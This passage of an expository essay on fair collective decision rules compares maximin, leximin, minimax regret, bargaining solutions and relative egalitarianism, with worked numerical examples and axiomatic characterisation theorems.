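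The conflict is less pressing when a group decides repeatedly than when it decides only once. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies its use of ex ante fairness by treating a single allocation as a decision that recurs many times. If the two agents toss a coin for each of 100 prizes, the less lucky one wins about 46 on average, compared with 0 when there is only one prize. If they took turns, each would get exactly 50. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) proves a related result for a planner who hands out m goods in each of T rounds, when the agents' values vary at random. For a fixed plan of who gets what, the gap between the two versions grows no faster than m√(T ln T), so it shrinks towards zero per round.

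### The agent who can barely be helped

Suppose 100 agents must choose between two actions. Under Broad, 99 agents get 50 and the last gets 1. Under Narrow, everyone gets 1.1. The worst-off rule selects Narrow, which gives the last agent an extra 0.1 and leaves each of the others 48.9 worse off. It would still select Narrow if each of the others stood to lose a million. Leximin also selects Narrow, and allowing lotteries over the two actions doesn't change the result, because no lottery can give the last agent more than 1.1. In the weighted sum of payoffs given by the minimax theorem, all the weight falls on that agent.

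The last agent would have much less influence if nothing could help it. Its welfare would then be 1 under both actions, so they would tie under the worst-off rule, and leximin would choose Broad. A gain of 0.0001 under Narrow is enough to make both rules choose Narrow, so an error in measuring one agent's welfare could decide what happens to the other 99.

Cousins traces this behaviour to the assumption that moving a small enough amount of utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one is always an improvement, however much of it is wasted in the transfer. Cousins and colleagues warn that a learning system with this objective may, to everyone else's detriment, serve beneficiaries who are hard or impossible to satisfy. Harsanyi used such cases to object to Rawls on moral grounds. Measuring losses instead of welfare would remove this problem, since the last agent can lose only 0.1 here.

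Ignoring the worst-off entirely also has drawbacks. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give the example of restoring electricity after a disaster. Sending crews to cities first reconnects the most households quickly but may leave rural areas dark for a very long time. Chen and Hooker want to give some priority to those in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost", and several rules attempt this.

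One of them averages the utilitarian and worst-off scores. Cousins shows that this is the same as limiting how unfavourable the weights can be. If every agent must keep at least a fraction γ of an equal share of the weight, the score becomes

γ × (average utility) + (1 − γ) × (lowest utility)

Broad has an average of 49.51 and a minimum of 1, while both figures are 1.1 for Narrow. Broad therefore wins once γ exceeds about 0.002. A very small concession to the other agents is enough here, but the formula gives no general way to choose its size. Chen and Hooker criticize such averages for this, and make a similar complaint about alpha-fairness, the power-mean scale from the first section with α = 1 − t. Under alpha-fairness, a unit gain for an agent at 1 offsets a loss of about 50^α units for an agent at 50. Narrow overtakes Broad only when α is above 49.

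Hooker and Williams's rule, which dates from 2012, uses a threshold Δ measured in units of utility. For two agents, the score is

- u_1 + u_2, if the utilities differ by at least Δ;
- 2 min{u_1, u_2} + Δ, if they differ by less.

The added Δ makes the two formulas meet at the boundary. With n agents and a lowest utility of m, the score is

(n − 1)Δ + nm + Σ_i max{0, u_i − m − Δ}

The rule treats anyone within Δ of the worst-off agent as equally badly off, and counts everyone further up at full value apart from a constant. With Δ = 10, Broad scores 4,951 and Narrow 1,100. Narrow wins only if Δ is above about 48.9, which is very close to the welfare each of the 99 loses under Narrow. Because Δ has the same units as welfare, people can discuss its size in terms of the case at hand, for example by asking how much worse off than others a patient must be to deserve priority.

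With Δ = 3, this rule gives the vectors (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) the same score, because the second and third agents are both within the threshold. Worse, (0, 2, 4) scores 7 and (0, 3, 3) scores 6, so a transfer from the best-off agent to a worse-off one lowers the score. Chen and Hooker repair the indifference by maximising a series of scores, as leximin does (they call it "leximax"). They fix the lowest utility first, then the next lowest, and switch to the plain sum once the next agent is outside the threshold. Some transfers towards the worse-off can still lower the scores. On problems of health spending and emergency shelters, the method took from under a second to 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

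Thresholds can also work in the opposite direction. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods, describes a rule that is utilitarian until inequality becomes unacceptable and then gives priority to the worst-off. This rule suits a group that mainly fears extreme inequality, but it doesn't prevent an agent who can barely be helped from determining the group's choice. The gap of 49 under Broad is the kind of inequality that would trigger the switch, and the choice would go back to Narrow.

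### How hard the best action is to find

Any of these rules takes a minute to apply to a table of four actions. But when agents share out indivisible goods, each possible allocation is an action, and the number of allocations grows exponentially with the number of goods. There are more than a quadrillion ways to allocate 50 goods between two agents.

The best-off rule avoids the search as long as nobody minds having more, because it gives everything to the agent who values the full set most. The utilitarian rule is also easy to apply when each agent's utility is additive, meaning that the value of a set is the sum of the values of its items. Each item then goes to the agent who values it most.

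The worst-off rule has no such shortcut, because giving one item to an agent changes who needs the next. Suppose two agents agree that five goods are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The highest possible minimum is 15, half the total, and the way to reach it is to give one agent the goods worth 8 and 7 and the other agent the rest. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. With additive utilities, Kawase and Sumita report, even guaranteeing more than half of the best possible minimum is NP-hard. Dividing agents into groups can be harder still. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for one type of game among n agents can guarantee to come within a factor much smaller than n of the best minimum.

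Lotteries make the problem easier because the minimax theorem lets us work with weighted sums of the members' utilities. For any given weights, the best action is the one with the highest weighted sum, which we can find item by item when utilities are additive. Kawase and Sumita's algorithm solves a sequence of these problems, adjusting the weights each time, and combines the answers into the best lottery. Hartman and colleagues extend the method to leximin and to any problem for which a utilitarian solver exists. If the solver guarantees only a fraction of the best sum, the lottery achieves the same fraction of the leximin optimum.

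The efficiency comes from settling for the ex ante version. In the example with five goods, a separate coin toss for each item gives both agents an expected value of 15, so nobody needs to find the equal split. However, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of them gets nothing.

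## Minimising the greatest loss

In the original table, the worst-off rule selects C's favourite, R, because nobody does worse than C under any of the four actions. The worst-loss rule is based on how much each agent gives up, and it selects S, where the largest loss is smallest. The losses of A, B and C are (3, 3, 1) under S, compared with (0, 8, 3) under P, (5, 0, 1) under Q and (6, 5, 0) under R.

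Under S, C ends up with less than A or B, but it loses only 1, because the most it could have had is 4. Moving from S to R would spare C that loss of 1, but A would lose another 3 and B another 2.

### When the two rules coincide

Suppose every agent has the same peak, M. Then L_i(a) = M − u_i(a) for every agent, and

max_i L_i(a) = M − min_i u_i(a)

The agent who loses most is the agent who ends up with least. Since M is the same for every action, the worst-loss and worst-off rules rank the actions in the same order.

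When the peaks differ, we can make them equal by adding a constant to each agent's utilities, which leaves all the losses unchanged. If we add 1 to B's utilities and 6 to C's, every peak in the table becomes 10. The lowest utilities are then 2 for P, 5 for Q, 4 for R and 7 for S, so the worst-off rule selects S, as the worst-loss rule does. The worst-loss rule is thus always the same as the worst-off rule applied to utilities shifted so that all agents' favourites count as equally good.

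Rescaling each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also makes the peaks equal. The lowest rescaled utilities are 0 for P, 1/6 for Q, 0 for R and 1/2 for S, and the largest losses are 1, 5/6, 1 and 1/2 respectively, so both rules pick S.

Rescaling lines up the peaks, but it also treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for every agent. One unit of the original utility becomes 1/6 for A, 1/8 for B and 1/3 for C, so C's units count twice as much as A's. If the original units were comparable between agents, rescaling discards that information, and if they were not, it introduces a comparison by convention. That convention might be defended as equal treatment, but it doesn't measure how much the agents have at stake.

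Broad gives 99 agents 50 each and the last agent 1, while Narrow gives everyone 1.1. In the original units, the worst-loss rule selects Broad, because its largest loss is 0.1 and Narrow's is 48.9. Rescaling turns both losses into 1, so the two actions tie. If the group can use lotteries, the rule picks Broad with a probability of 99.8% in the original units and 50% after rescaling. Rescaling therefore restores much of the influence of the last agent, whose welfare barely depends on the choice.

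### States of the world and members of a group

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) sets out the rule now called minimax regret. This rule is the counterpart of the worst-loss rule for one person facing uncertainty. The loss in each possible state is the difference between what the person could have obtained by knowing the state and what the chosen act yields.

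The statistician Abraham Wald stated his rule in terms of the worst income, not the worst loss. Savage at first took the idea of loss to be Wald's own, because Wald regarded problems where the best attainable income is zero in every state as typical. The two rules coincide whenever that income is the same in every state.

Savage's ladder example shows why the loss rule and the income rule can differ in other cases. A person suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one yields −1 unit of utility, while using the old one yields −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test yields −1.45 on average, which is worse than the −1 from buying a new one, so a person who maximises the worst expected income discards the ladder whatever the test shows. But always buying a new ladder means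 a loss of 2 if the old one is sound. Following the test reduces the largest expected loss to 0.45, so a person who minimises that loss uses the test.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) contains a similar contrast. A planner knows the average welfare under an existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who would vote for a new one, but not how much anybody would gain or lose. A maximin planner always keeps the existing policy, because the new one might be worse. A minimax-regret planner adopts the new policy if its vote share exceeds the current average welfare. If that average is 0.4, a 45% vote is enough, but if it is 0.7, 60% is too little. This planner minimises the greatest regret across possible states of the world, and the welfare in each state is an average over people, so the rule gives no special protection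 to the person who loses most.

Savage also proposed a "group minimax rule", with people in place of states. He called the parallel with his earlier rule "only a pun, though a fruitful one". The members of his group share one utility function but hold different beliefs, like an idealised jury. Each member's loss is the expected utility of the act that member considers best minus the expected utility of the act the group takes, both calculated from the member's own probabilities.

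Suppose Peter and Paul must jointly bet on how an electorate has voted. Peter is certain that 55% voted for a proposal, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Without further evidence, the best they can do is toss a coin, which gives each an expected loss of 0.5. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each man's expected loss falls to about 0.0008, because each thinks the sample's majority will almost certainly match his belief. Both can accept this plan, although one of them will be disappointed when they count the sample.

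Because Peter and Paul have the same utility function, their losses are on the same scale. But A, B and C disagree about which outcomes are good, so anyone who applies the worst-loss rule to them must separately justify putting their losses on a common scale.

Savage's main argument for the group rule applies even when members have different utility functions. If the largest loss is small, no member will see the decision as a serious mistake, and anyone who objects can only propose an alternative that gives some member at least as large a loss. In the table, every alternative to S gives some member a loss of at least 5.

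Savage nevertheless called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it ignores how many members hold an opinion. If one action gives 99 agents a loss of 10 each and the other gives a single agent a loss of 11, the worst-loss rule selects the first. Savage suggested that a group might minimise the average loss instead. This is equivalent to the utilitarian rule, because the average peak is the same whichever action the group takes. In the table, it selects Q.

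Ignoring the number of people affected can be deliberate. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) considers how to divide the places in an experiment among groups of people when a planner will later decide whether to adopt a treatment for each group. Each group's loss is the benefit of the best decision for that group minus the benefit of the decision made. If the ratio of signal to noise is the same in every group, minimising the greatest loss means giving every group the same number of places, whatever its size. This case is easier than the choice among P, Q, R and S, because the planner could in principle make the best decision for every group at once.

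### Equal fractions of the possible gain

In bargaining theory, two people can choose any of a set of agreements, and each gets a fallback utility, d_i, if they fail to agree. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, show that four axioms single out one solution, different from the one John Nash had proposed. If m_i is the most that person i could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than the fallback, the solution is the Pareto-efficient agreement for which

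(u_1 − d_1)/(m_1 − d_1) = (u_2 − d_2)/(m_2 − d_2)

Each person thus gets the same fraction of the largest gain open to them.

Suppose two agents divide 90 units of a good. The first gets 2 units of utility from each unit of the good, the second gets 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Rule | Units to first | Units to second | Utilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 30 | 60 | 60, 60 | 120, 30 |
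| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 45 | 45 | 90, 45 | 90, 45 |
| Worst-loss | 60 | 30 | 120, 30 | 60, 60 |

The worst-off rule equalises utilities and gives more of the good to the agent who benefits less from each unit. The worst-loss rule equalises losses and gives more to the agent who benefits more from each unit. The bargaining solution gives each agent half of its best possible result, even if we multiply one agent's utilities by a million.

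With three or more agents, exactly equal fractions can be wasteful. On the 0-to-1 scale, the best lottery over P, Q, R and S picks S with probability 8/9 and P with probability 1/9. A and B each get 5/9 and C gets about 0.59, and lowering C's share to 5/9 would help nobody. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) avoids this waste by applying leximin to normalised utilities, which extends the bargaining solution to any number of people.

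Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, calls a closely related rule for social choice *relative egalitarianism*. The rule rescales each person's utilities so that the worst acceptable alternative scores 0 and the best scores 1, then ranks all alternatives, including lotteries, by leximin. It has no fallback and produces a complete ranking instead of a single agreement.

Sprumont proves that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Three are familiar: the strong Pareto principle, anonymity (swapping people's preferences doesn't affect the ranking) and separability (people who are indifferent between two alternatives don't affect how society ranks those two). The fourth, preference for compromise, applies when two alternatives divide society and everyone finds a third better than the one they like less and no better than the one they like more. Society must then rank the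 third at least as high as the lower-ranked of the two. The fifth is that adding new alternatives must not change the ranking of the old ones if everyone's best and worst alternatives stay the same.

Preference for compromise is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose two agents get (1, 0) from one action, (0, 1) from another and (0.01, 0.01) from a third. The third action gives each agent almost nothing, but it is a compromise in Sprumont's sense, and relative egalitarianism ranks it above both others. A coin toss between the first two would give each agent an expected 0.5, so the problem is serious only when the group can't or won't use a lottery.

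These rules differ in whose losses or gains they compare, in the points from which they measure them, and in the units they use.

| Rule | Compares | Measured from | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | States of the world, for one person | The best act in each state | One person's utility |
| Savage's group rule | People with different beliefs | The act each person expects to be best | A shared utility function |
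| Worst-loss rule | Agents with different utility functions | Each agent's favourite available action | A common scale that someone must justify |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution | Two bargainers | Each bargainer's fallback | The bargainer's largest possible gain |
| Relative egalitarianism | Any number of people | Each person's worst acceptable alternative | The person's distance from worst to best |

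### Rejected actions that change the choice

If we add to the original table an action T that gives 13 to B and nothing to A or C, B's peak rises from 9 to 13. B's loss under S therefore rises from 3 to 7, while the largest loss under Q remains 5, so the group switches from S to Q. The group doesn't choose T, because A's loss would be 10, but adding T has still reversed the ranking of S and Q. The worst-off rule still selects R, because it scores each action without reference to the others.

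Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the behaviour to a shopper switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He thinks this is absurd in a single person but not in a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that it could have goose.

Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds an artificial option with suitable costs. With agents in place of scenarios, an agenda-setter can make any agent's favourite win. To obtain R, for example, we could add an action that gives C 100, B nothing and A −200. C's losses under P, Q, R and S become 99, 97, 96 and 97, which are larger than anyone else's, so R's largest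 loss is the smallest of the four. The group never takes the added action, because it gives A a loss of 210.

However, adding an action changes the losses from existing actions only if it becomes some agent's new favourite, because otherwise no peak changes. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior version of a product makes shoppers more likely to buy the original. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the same limited form of independence as one of its axioms for minimax regret.

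Removing an action can also change how a player ranks the others. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No fixed preference order can produce these choices, so describing the rule requires specifying a choice for each set of available actions.

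Rescaling makes the problem worse, because it lets even an action that everybody agrees to reject change the result. Suppose we add U = (−20, 1, 1) to the original table. U is worse than P for A and no better for B or C. No peak changes, so the worst-loss rule in original units still selects S. But A's scale now runs from −20 to 10, which raises its rescaled utility to 0.83 under Q and 0.90 under S. The lowest rescaled utility is now 2/3 for Q and 5/8 for S, so the group switches to Q, and A gets 5 instead of 7.

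Sprumont's rule considers only "acceptable" alternatives, those that are feasible and just in a weak sense, such as being lawful. Excluding U as unacceptable would restore S. Sprumont reasonably calls drawing this boundary a fundamental ethical issue, but a dispute about which actions deserve consideration can then turn into a dispute about how much each agent's interests count.

Sprumont also defends letting the ranking of two options depend to some extent on which others are available. Suppose a and b are the only options, and one person prefers a while another prefers b. Fairness gives no reason to favour either option. Now suppose there is a third option, c, which the first person ranks last and the second ranks first. Option b is then in the middle for both people, while a is the first person's top choice and the second's last. This makes b a compromise, which seems a good reason to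 rank it higher than a.

Another defence of relative egalitarianism is that it needs no information about who is better off or who gains more. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies social choice theory to systems with several agents, cites Arrow's result that without such comparisons no rule for ranking three or more outcomes can combine unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the absence of a dictator. Relative egalitarianism gives up independence. This defence doesn't apply to the worst-loss rule in original units, which does compare gains and losses between agents. The utilitarian rule makes the same kind of comparison, and its ranking of two actions never depends on a third.

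### Grand ambitions and overstated losses

Suppose the first agent in the 90-unit example gets 9 units of utility from each unit of the good instead of 2. The worst-loss rule now gives it 81 units of the good, the bargaining solution still gives it 45, and the worst-off rule gives it 9. An agent that gets more utility from the good therefore gains influence under the worst-loss rule, because any compromise leaves it far below its ideal. That may be right if the high utility reflects an urgent need, but it is harder to defend if the agent has acquired expensive tastes. Rescaling removes the advantage whether it comes from need or taste.

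An agent can also gain by exaggerating its ambitions, as it can under the best-off rule. In the original table, if B claims that Q is worth 13 to it instead of 9, its reported loss under S becomes 7, and the group switches to Q, where the largest reported loss is 5. Any claim above 11 would be enough.

Rescaling limits how much a member can exaggerate, but members can still gain by lying. B can report that every action except Q is worthless to it. The lowest rescaled utility for S then falls to 0, while Q's stays at 1/6, so Q wins. Under the worst-off rule, B would instead understate its utility from R. If it reported only 2, Q and S would tie for first place, and B prefers both to R.

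Overstated losses are harder to detect than false claims of poverty. After the group has acted, an organiser may be able to see how B is doing, but nobody can see how B would have done under the action the group didn't take. Savage objected to the word "regret" partly because it suggests that people always find out what they have lost.

### Choosing the baseline

*Maximin Safety* compares each outcome with the worst one available, rather than the best, and maximises the smallest margin above it. For A, B and C, P scores 0, Q 1, R 0 and S 2, so S wins again. In the division of 90 units, however, each agent's worst outcome is 0, so this baseline gives the same division as the worst-off rule, and the first agent gets 30 units instead of 60.

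Using the status quo as the baseline strongly favours whatever is already in place, though it may look more neutral. If we score each action by the smallest gain it gives any agent over the status quo, the status quo scores 0, and another action scores more only if everyone gains. None of P, Q, R and S is better for everyone than any of the others, so whichever of them came first would stay. This is reasonable if the agents have a right to what they now have, but not if they got it by luck or force.

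A fallback builds bargaining power into the result. If two agents divide 100 units of utility and both would otherwise get nothing, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each 50. If the first could secure 40 alone, each could gain at most 60 from an agreement. Each gets half of that gain, so the first ends up with 70 and the second with 30. This makes sense if the first agent would otherwise walk away. But if its 40 comes from an ability to seize resources, the solution rewards that ability.

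Agents that use different measures may fail to cooperate at all. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The worst-off rule favours Stravinsky. The worst-loss rule favours Bach, because the largest loss is 1 under Bach and 2 under Stravinsky. A rule that equalises relative gains favours letting a coin toss decide for both players, which gives each an expected three quarters of its best result. If one player follows the worst-off rule and the other the worst-loss rule, both get nothing. In their experiments, learning agents trained separately to pursue different ideas of a good joint outcome often failed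 to cooperate, and agents that could switch between several such ideas did better.

### Loss or welfare

Loss is the better measure when an agent's low welfare has little to do with the decision. C is badly off under every action, and letting C decide would lower A's and B's welfare by much more than it would raise C's. Loss also suits a group whose members can leave, because each of them will compare the group's choice with what they could have had. We can also use it when we can compare how much agents gain but not how well off they are.

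Welfare is a better measure than loss when the group is responsible for relieving hardship. Suppose one action gives two agents (100, 2) and another gives them (90, 8). The worst-loss rule selects the first action, because it leaves the second agent only 6 below its best outcome, while the other action leaves the first agent 10 below its best. Someone might think the 6 matters more because it would go to an agent who has almost nothing, but that judgement depends on the agents' levels of welfare, which can't be recovered from the losses.

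Welfare is also a safer measure than loss if somebody has already narrowed the options unfairly. If Q is removed from the original table, B's peak falls from 9 to 6, and its loss under S falls from 3 to 0. B then has no complaint against S, even though it gets the same 6 as before and has lost its best option. The worst-off rule avoids this problem because removing an option doesn't change B's utility from the remaining actions.

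## Which assumptions lead to each rule

The axiom of independence requires the ranking of two actions to depend only on the agents' utilities under those two actions. As the removal of Q showed, the worst-loss rule violates this axiom, so no theorem that assumes independence can lead to it. The other three rules satisfy the axiom.

If a rule satisfies independence and two other conditions, and there are at least three actions, the group must use one fixed ranking of utility vectors for every decision. The first condition is that the rule gives a ranking whatever the agents' utility functions are. The second is that it treats two actions as equally good if every agent gets the same utility from both. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find this result implicit in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977).

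A fixed ranking of utility vectors cannot depend on how the utilities came about. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A rich person and a poor person have utilities of (10, 4) without a tax and (8, 7) with it. A cheerful motorcyclist and a miserable pedestrian have utilities of (10, 4) if the motorcyclist rides past, and (8, 7) if he falls into a ditch and the pedestrian enjoys the sight. Anyone who supports the tax because of these numbers must also prefer the accident.

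Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, want utility to measure lifetime well-being in a broad sense that includes autonomy, liberty and good relationships. This broad definition answers critics who think utility leaves out something valuable in a person's own life. It doesn't help much with the pedestrian, whose pleasure is real. To discount that pleasure we need to know its source, which the utility vector doesn't record.

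### The axioms

Let u and v be the utility vectors of two actions. We write u ≻ v if u is better, u ~ v if they are equally good, and u ≿ v if u is at least as good. The ranking must be complete and transitive. The axioms are:

- Anonymity: if v contains the same numbers as u in a different order, then u ~ v.
- Weak Pareto: if u_i > v_i for every agent i, then u ≻ v.
- Strong Pareto: if u_i ≥ v_i for every agent and u_i > v_i for at least one, then u ≻ v.
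- Separability: suppose some agents have the same utility in u as in v. If we move those agents to other levels, again the same in both vectors, the ranking of u and v doesn't change.
- Invariance to a common increasing rescaling: for every strictly increasing function φ, u ≿ v exactly when (φ(u_1), …, φ(u_n)) ≿ (φ(v_1), …, φ(v_n)).

The last axiom allows only utility levels to be compared. φ can change the size of the gaps between utilities, but not who is better off than whom. A ranking that stays the same under every such φ therefore can't depend on the size of any gain or loss.

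Separability requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility of an agent who gets the same under both. Q and S have utilities (5, 9, 3) and (7, 6, 3), so C gets 3 either way. The worst-off rule ties them at 3, but if C had 100 under both, it would rank S higher, by 6 to 5. The best-off rule ranks Q higher, by 9 to 7, but would tie the two if C had 100. Both rules therefore violate separability, while leximin always ranks S higher here and leximax always ranks Q higher, whatever C gets. With only two agents, strong Pareto already implies separability.

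### How comparing levels lets one rank decide

Suppose two agents must choose between (5, 6) and (1, 10). The Pareto principle doesn't rank these options, because the first has the higher minimum and the second has the higher maximum. An increasing function φ that sends 1 to 1, 5 to 2, 6 to 3 and 10 to 1000 turns the options into (2, 3) and (1, 1000). The invariance axiom requires the new pair to be ranked the same way as the original pair.

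If one vector's numbers lie strictly between the other's in two conflicts, some increasing φ maps one conflict to the other. So the rule must always rank the narrower vector higher, always rank the wider one higher, or always rank them equally. Weak Pareto rules out the tie. If (5, 6) tied with (1, 10), so would (4, 5). By transitivity, (5, 6) would then tie with (4, 5), even though both agents do better under (5, 6).

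That leaves two possibilities. The lower utility determines the ranking if the narrower vector is always ranked higher, and the higher utility determines it if the wider vector is. Anonymity extends this result to cases in which the agents swap positions.

With more agents there are more ranks that could decide. Let u_(k) be the kth-lowest utility in u. Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, and the economist Kevin Roberts proved the general result. In d'Aspremont's statement, anonymity, strong Pareto and invariance to a common increasing rescaling imply that there is some rank r for which

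u_(r) > v_(r) implies u ≻ v

whatever happens at the other ranks. This is a positional dictatorship. The worst-off rule has r = 1 and the best-off rule has r = n, but r could also be the middle rank. In the table, the lowest rank selects R, the middle rank selects S, with a utility of 6, and the highest selects P. No rank selects Q, the action with the largest sum.

The theorem doesn't cover two vectors, u and v, that are equal at rank r. A continuous ranking has to tie them. If we add a small amount to everyone in u, the new vector ranks above v, and as that amount shrinks to zero, continuity makes u at least as good as v. The same argument works with u and v exchanged. But then the ranking violates strong Pareto, because one of the tied vectors may be better for some agents and worse for none. The choice between continuity and strong Pareto, which came up earlier with leximin, therefore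 arises at every rank.

### A dictating rank and a dictating person

If the group can't compare levels either, a stronger invariance axiom applies, and the group's ranking must stay the same when each agent's utilities undergo a separate increasing rescaling. Together with strong Pareto, this axiom leaves only serial dictatorships, with a fixed order of named agents. This is the setting of Arrow's theorem. Measuring each agent's gains precisely doesn't help unless we can also compare them between agents. Comparing two actions involves only two numbers per agent, and we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order by changing the zero and the unit of that agent's scale. We can't add anonymity either. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, show that it would force the group to rank all utility vectors as equally good.

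Dictatorship by a rank, unlike dictatorship by a person, requires comparing utilities between people, because different agents can hold the rank under different actions. The agent at that rank may even oppose the result. When we added 10 to C's utilities, the worst-off rule ranked S, with (7, 6, 13), above Q, with (5, 9, 13), although B, the worst-off agent under S, prefers Q. The word "dictatorship" is therefore misleading about who has power, though it conveys how little the other ranks count.

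Dictatorship by a person is an unfair procedure that need not produce unfair results. D’Aspremont and Gevers (2001) point out in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* that a dictator who is altruistic enough might even want what the worst-off rule recommends.

### Why only leximin and leximax remain

Separability rules out judging a group's choice by a middle-ranked member. Suppose a third agent gets utility x whether the first two get (5, 6) or (1, 10). If x is 0, the middle utility is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that maximizes the middle utility selects (5, 6). If x is 20, the middle utilities are 6 and 10, so the rule selects (1, 10). The rule's choice therefore depends on the utility of an agent the choice doesn't affect, which separability forbids.

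D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a ranking is either leximin or leximax if it satisfies independence, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and invariance to a common increasing rescaling of utilities. Their theorem assumes that there are at least three actions and that the rule works for all possible utility functions.

For two agents, the argument about (5, 6) and (1, 10) is nearly the whole proof. It shows that either the lower or the higher utility decides every conflict between them, and strong Pareto settles the choice when the deciding utilities are equal. With more agents, we take any two who disagree while everyone else is indifferent. Anonymity lets us ignore their names. A common rescaling turns their four utilities into those of any other such conflict, and separability lets us restore the indifferent agents' original utilities. One verdict therefore determines the rest, so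 either the worse-off agent wins every two-agent conflict of this shape or the better-off agent does.

The remaining step, from conflicts between two agents to conflicts among many, has stronger consequences than it may seem to. In the earlier example, Broad gives 99 agents 50 each and the last agent 1, while Narrow gives everyone 1.1. Suppose the worse-off agent takes priority in every two-person conflict. Starting from Broad, we lower one of the 99 from 50 to 1.1 and raise the last agent from 1 to 1.001. This counts as an improvement, since 1 < 1.001 < 1.1 < 50. We then do the same with each of the other 98, adding 0.001 to the last agent each time. After 99 steps, the last agent has 1.099 and everyone else has 1.1, which is worse than Narrow by strong Pareto. By transitivity, Narrow is better than Broad.

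Someone might accept giving priority to the worse-off of two people but refuse to let one person outweigh 99 others. d'Aspremont warns that restricting the principle to small conflicts doesn't prevent this. In the example, each step involves only two agents, but the steps together let one person outweigh 99.

### Does the equity axiom assume its conclusion?

To get from "leximin or leximax" to leximin, we need an axiom that favours the worse-off. Peter Hammond's equity axiom covers two agents, i and j, when everyone else is indifferent:

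if v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j, then u ≿ v.

Given a fixed ranking of utility vectors, anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity together imply leximin, so separability and restrictions on comparing gains are unnecessary. With two agents, the proof uses one intermediate vector. For example, (5, 6) is better than (2, 3) by strong Pareto, and (2, 3) is at least as good as (1, 10) by Hammond equity, so (5, 6) is better than (1, 10).

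Assuming Hammond equity comes close to assuming leximin. For two agents, strong Pareto and anonymity leave open only the cases in which both welfare levels in one vector lie between those in the other. Hammond equity settles these cases regardless of how much either agent gains or loses. d'Aspremont and Gevers called this feature controversial in 2002, since the gain to the worse-off can be arbitrarily small. The theorem extends the result from two agents to any number, which gives a reason to doubt the axiom as well as a reason to accept leximin.

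Minimal equity is a much weaker condition. It requires only one case in which v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j, everyone else is indifferent, and u ≿ v. The utilitarian rule satisfies it too. In the 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers defined it as the condition that the rule is not leximax, adding that it "requires no comments". Using that definition to choose between leximin and leximax is circular, though the definition itself is harmless.

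The other axioms extend a single judgement to cases where it is much less plausible. Suppose we prefer (9, 9.1) to (1, 9.2), as most people would. Rescaling both people's welfare in the same way then commits us to preferring (1.0001, 1.0002) to (1, 1,000,000). If we start instead with the judgement that (1, 1,000,000) is better than (1.0001, 1.0002), we must prefer (1, 9.2) to (9, 9.1), as leximax does. A person can coherently hold both initial judgements by comparing the sizes of the gains. The invariance axiom forbids that comparison, so whichever rule minimal equity selects is extreme.

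Barrett (2018) argues in *Is Maximin egalitarian?* that existing derivations of the worst-off rule from equality and efficiency fail. On his account, any reasonable conception of equality depends on the gaps between people, whether absolute, relative or something in between, and even absolute gaps require comparisons of differences. We can complete some derivations by allowing only comparisons of levels, but then we can't say how unequal anything is. This undermines the idea that leximin follows from caring about equality while knowing only who is better off than whom, though someone could still defend leximin by appeal to priority for the worst-off instead of equality.

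### What comparing gains adds

We now reverse the information: gains are comparable between agents and levels are not. The invariance axiom becomes

u ≿ v exactly when (a_1 + b·u_1, …, a_n + b·u_n) ≿ (a_1 + b·v_1, …, a_n + b·v_n)

for any constants a_i and any common b > 0. Each agent's zero is arbitrary, but all agents share a unit. With anonymity and weak Pareto, this axiom leaves only the utilitarian rule.

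d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted a short proof from the mathematician John Milnor. Take P and R, whose utilities both add up to 12. Anonymity lets us sort them into (1, 1, 10) and (4, 4, 4). The invariance axiom lets us subtract the same amount from both numbers in any position, so we subtract the smaller of each pair and get (0, 0, 6) and (3, 3, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 0, 6) and (0, 3, 3), and another subtraction gives (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 0). These contain the same numbers, so P and R are equally good.

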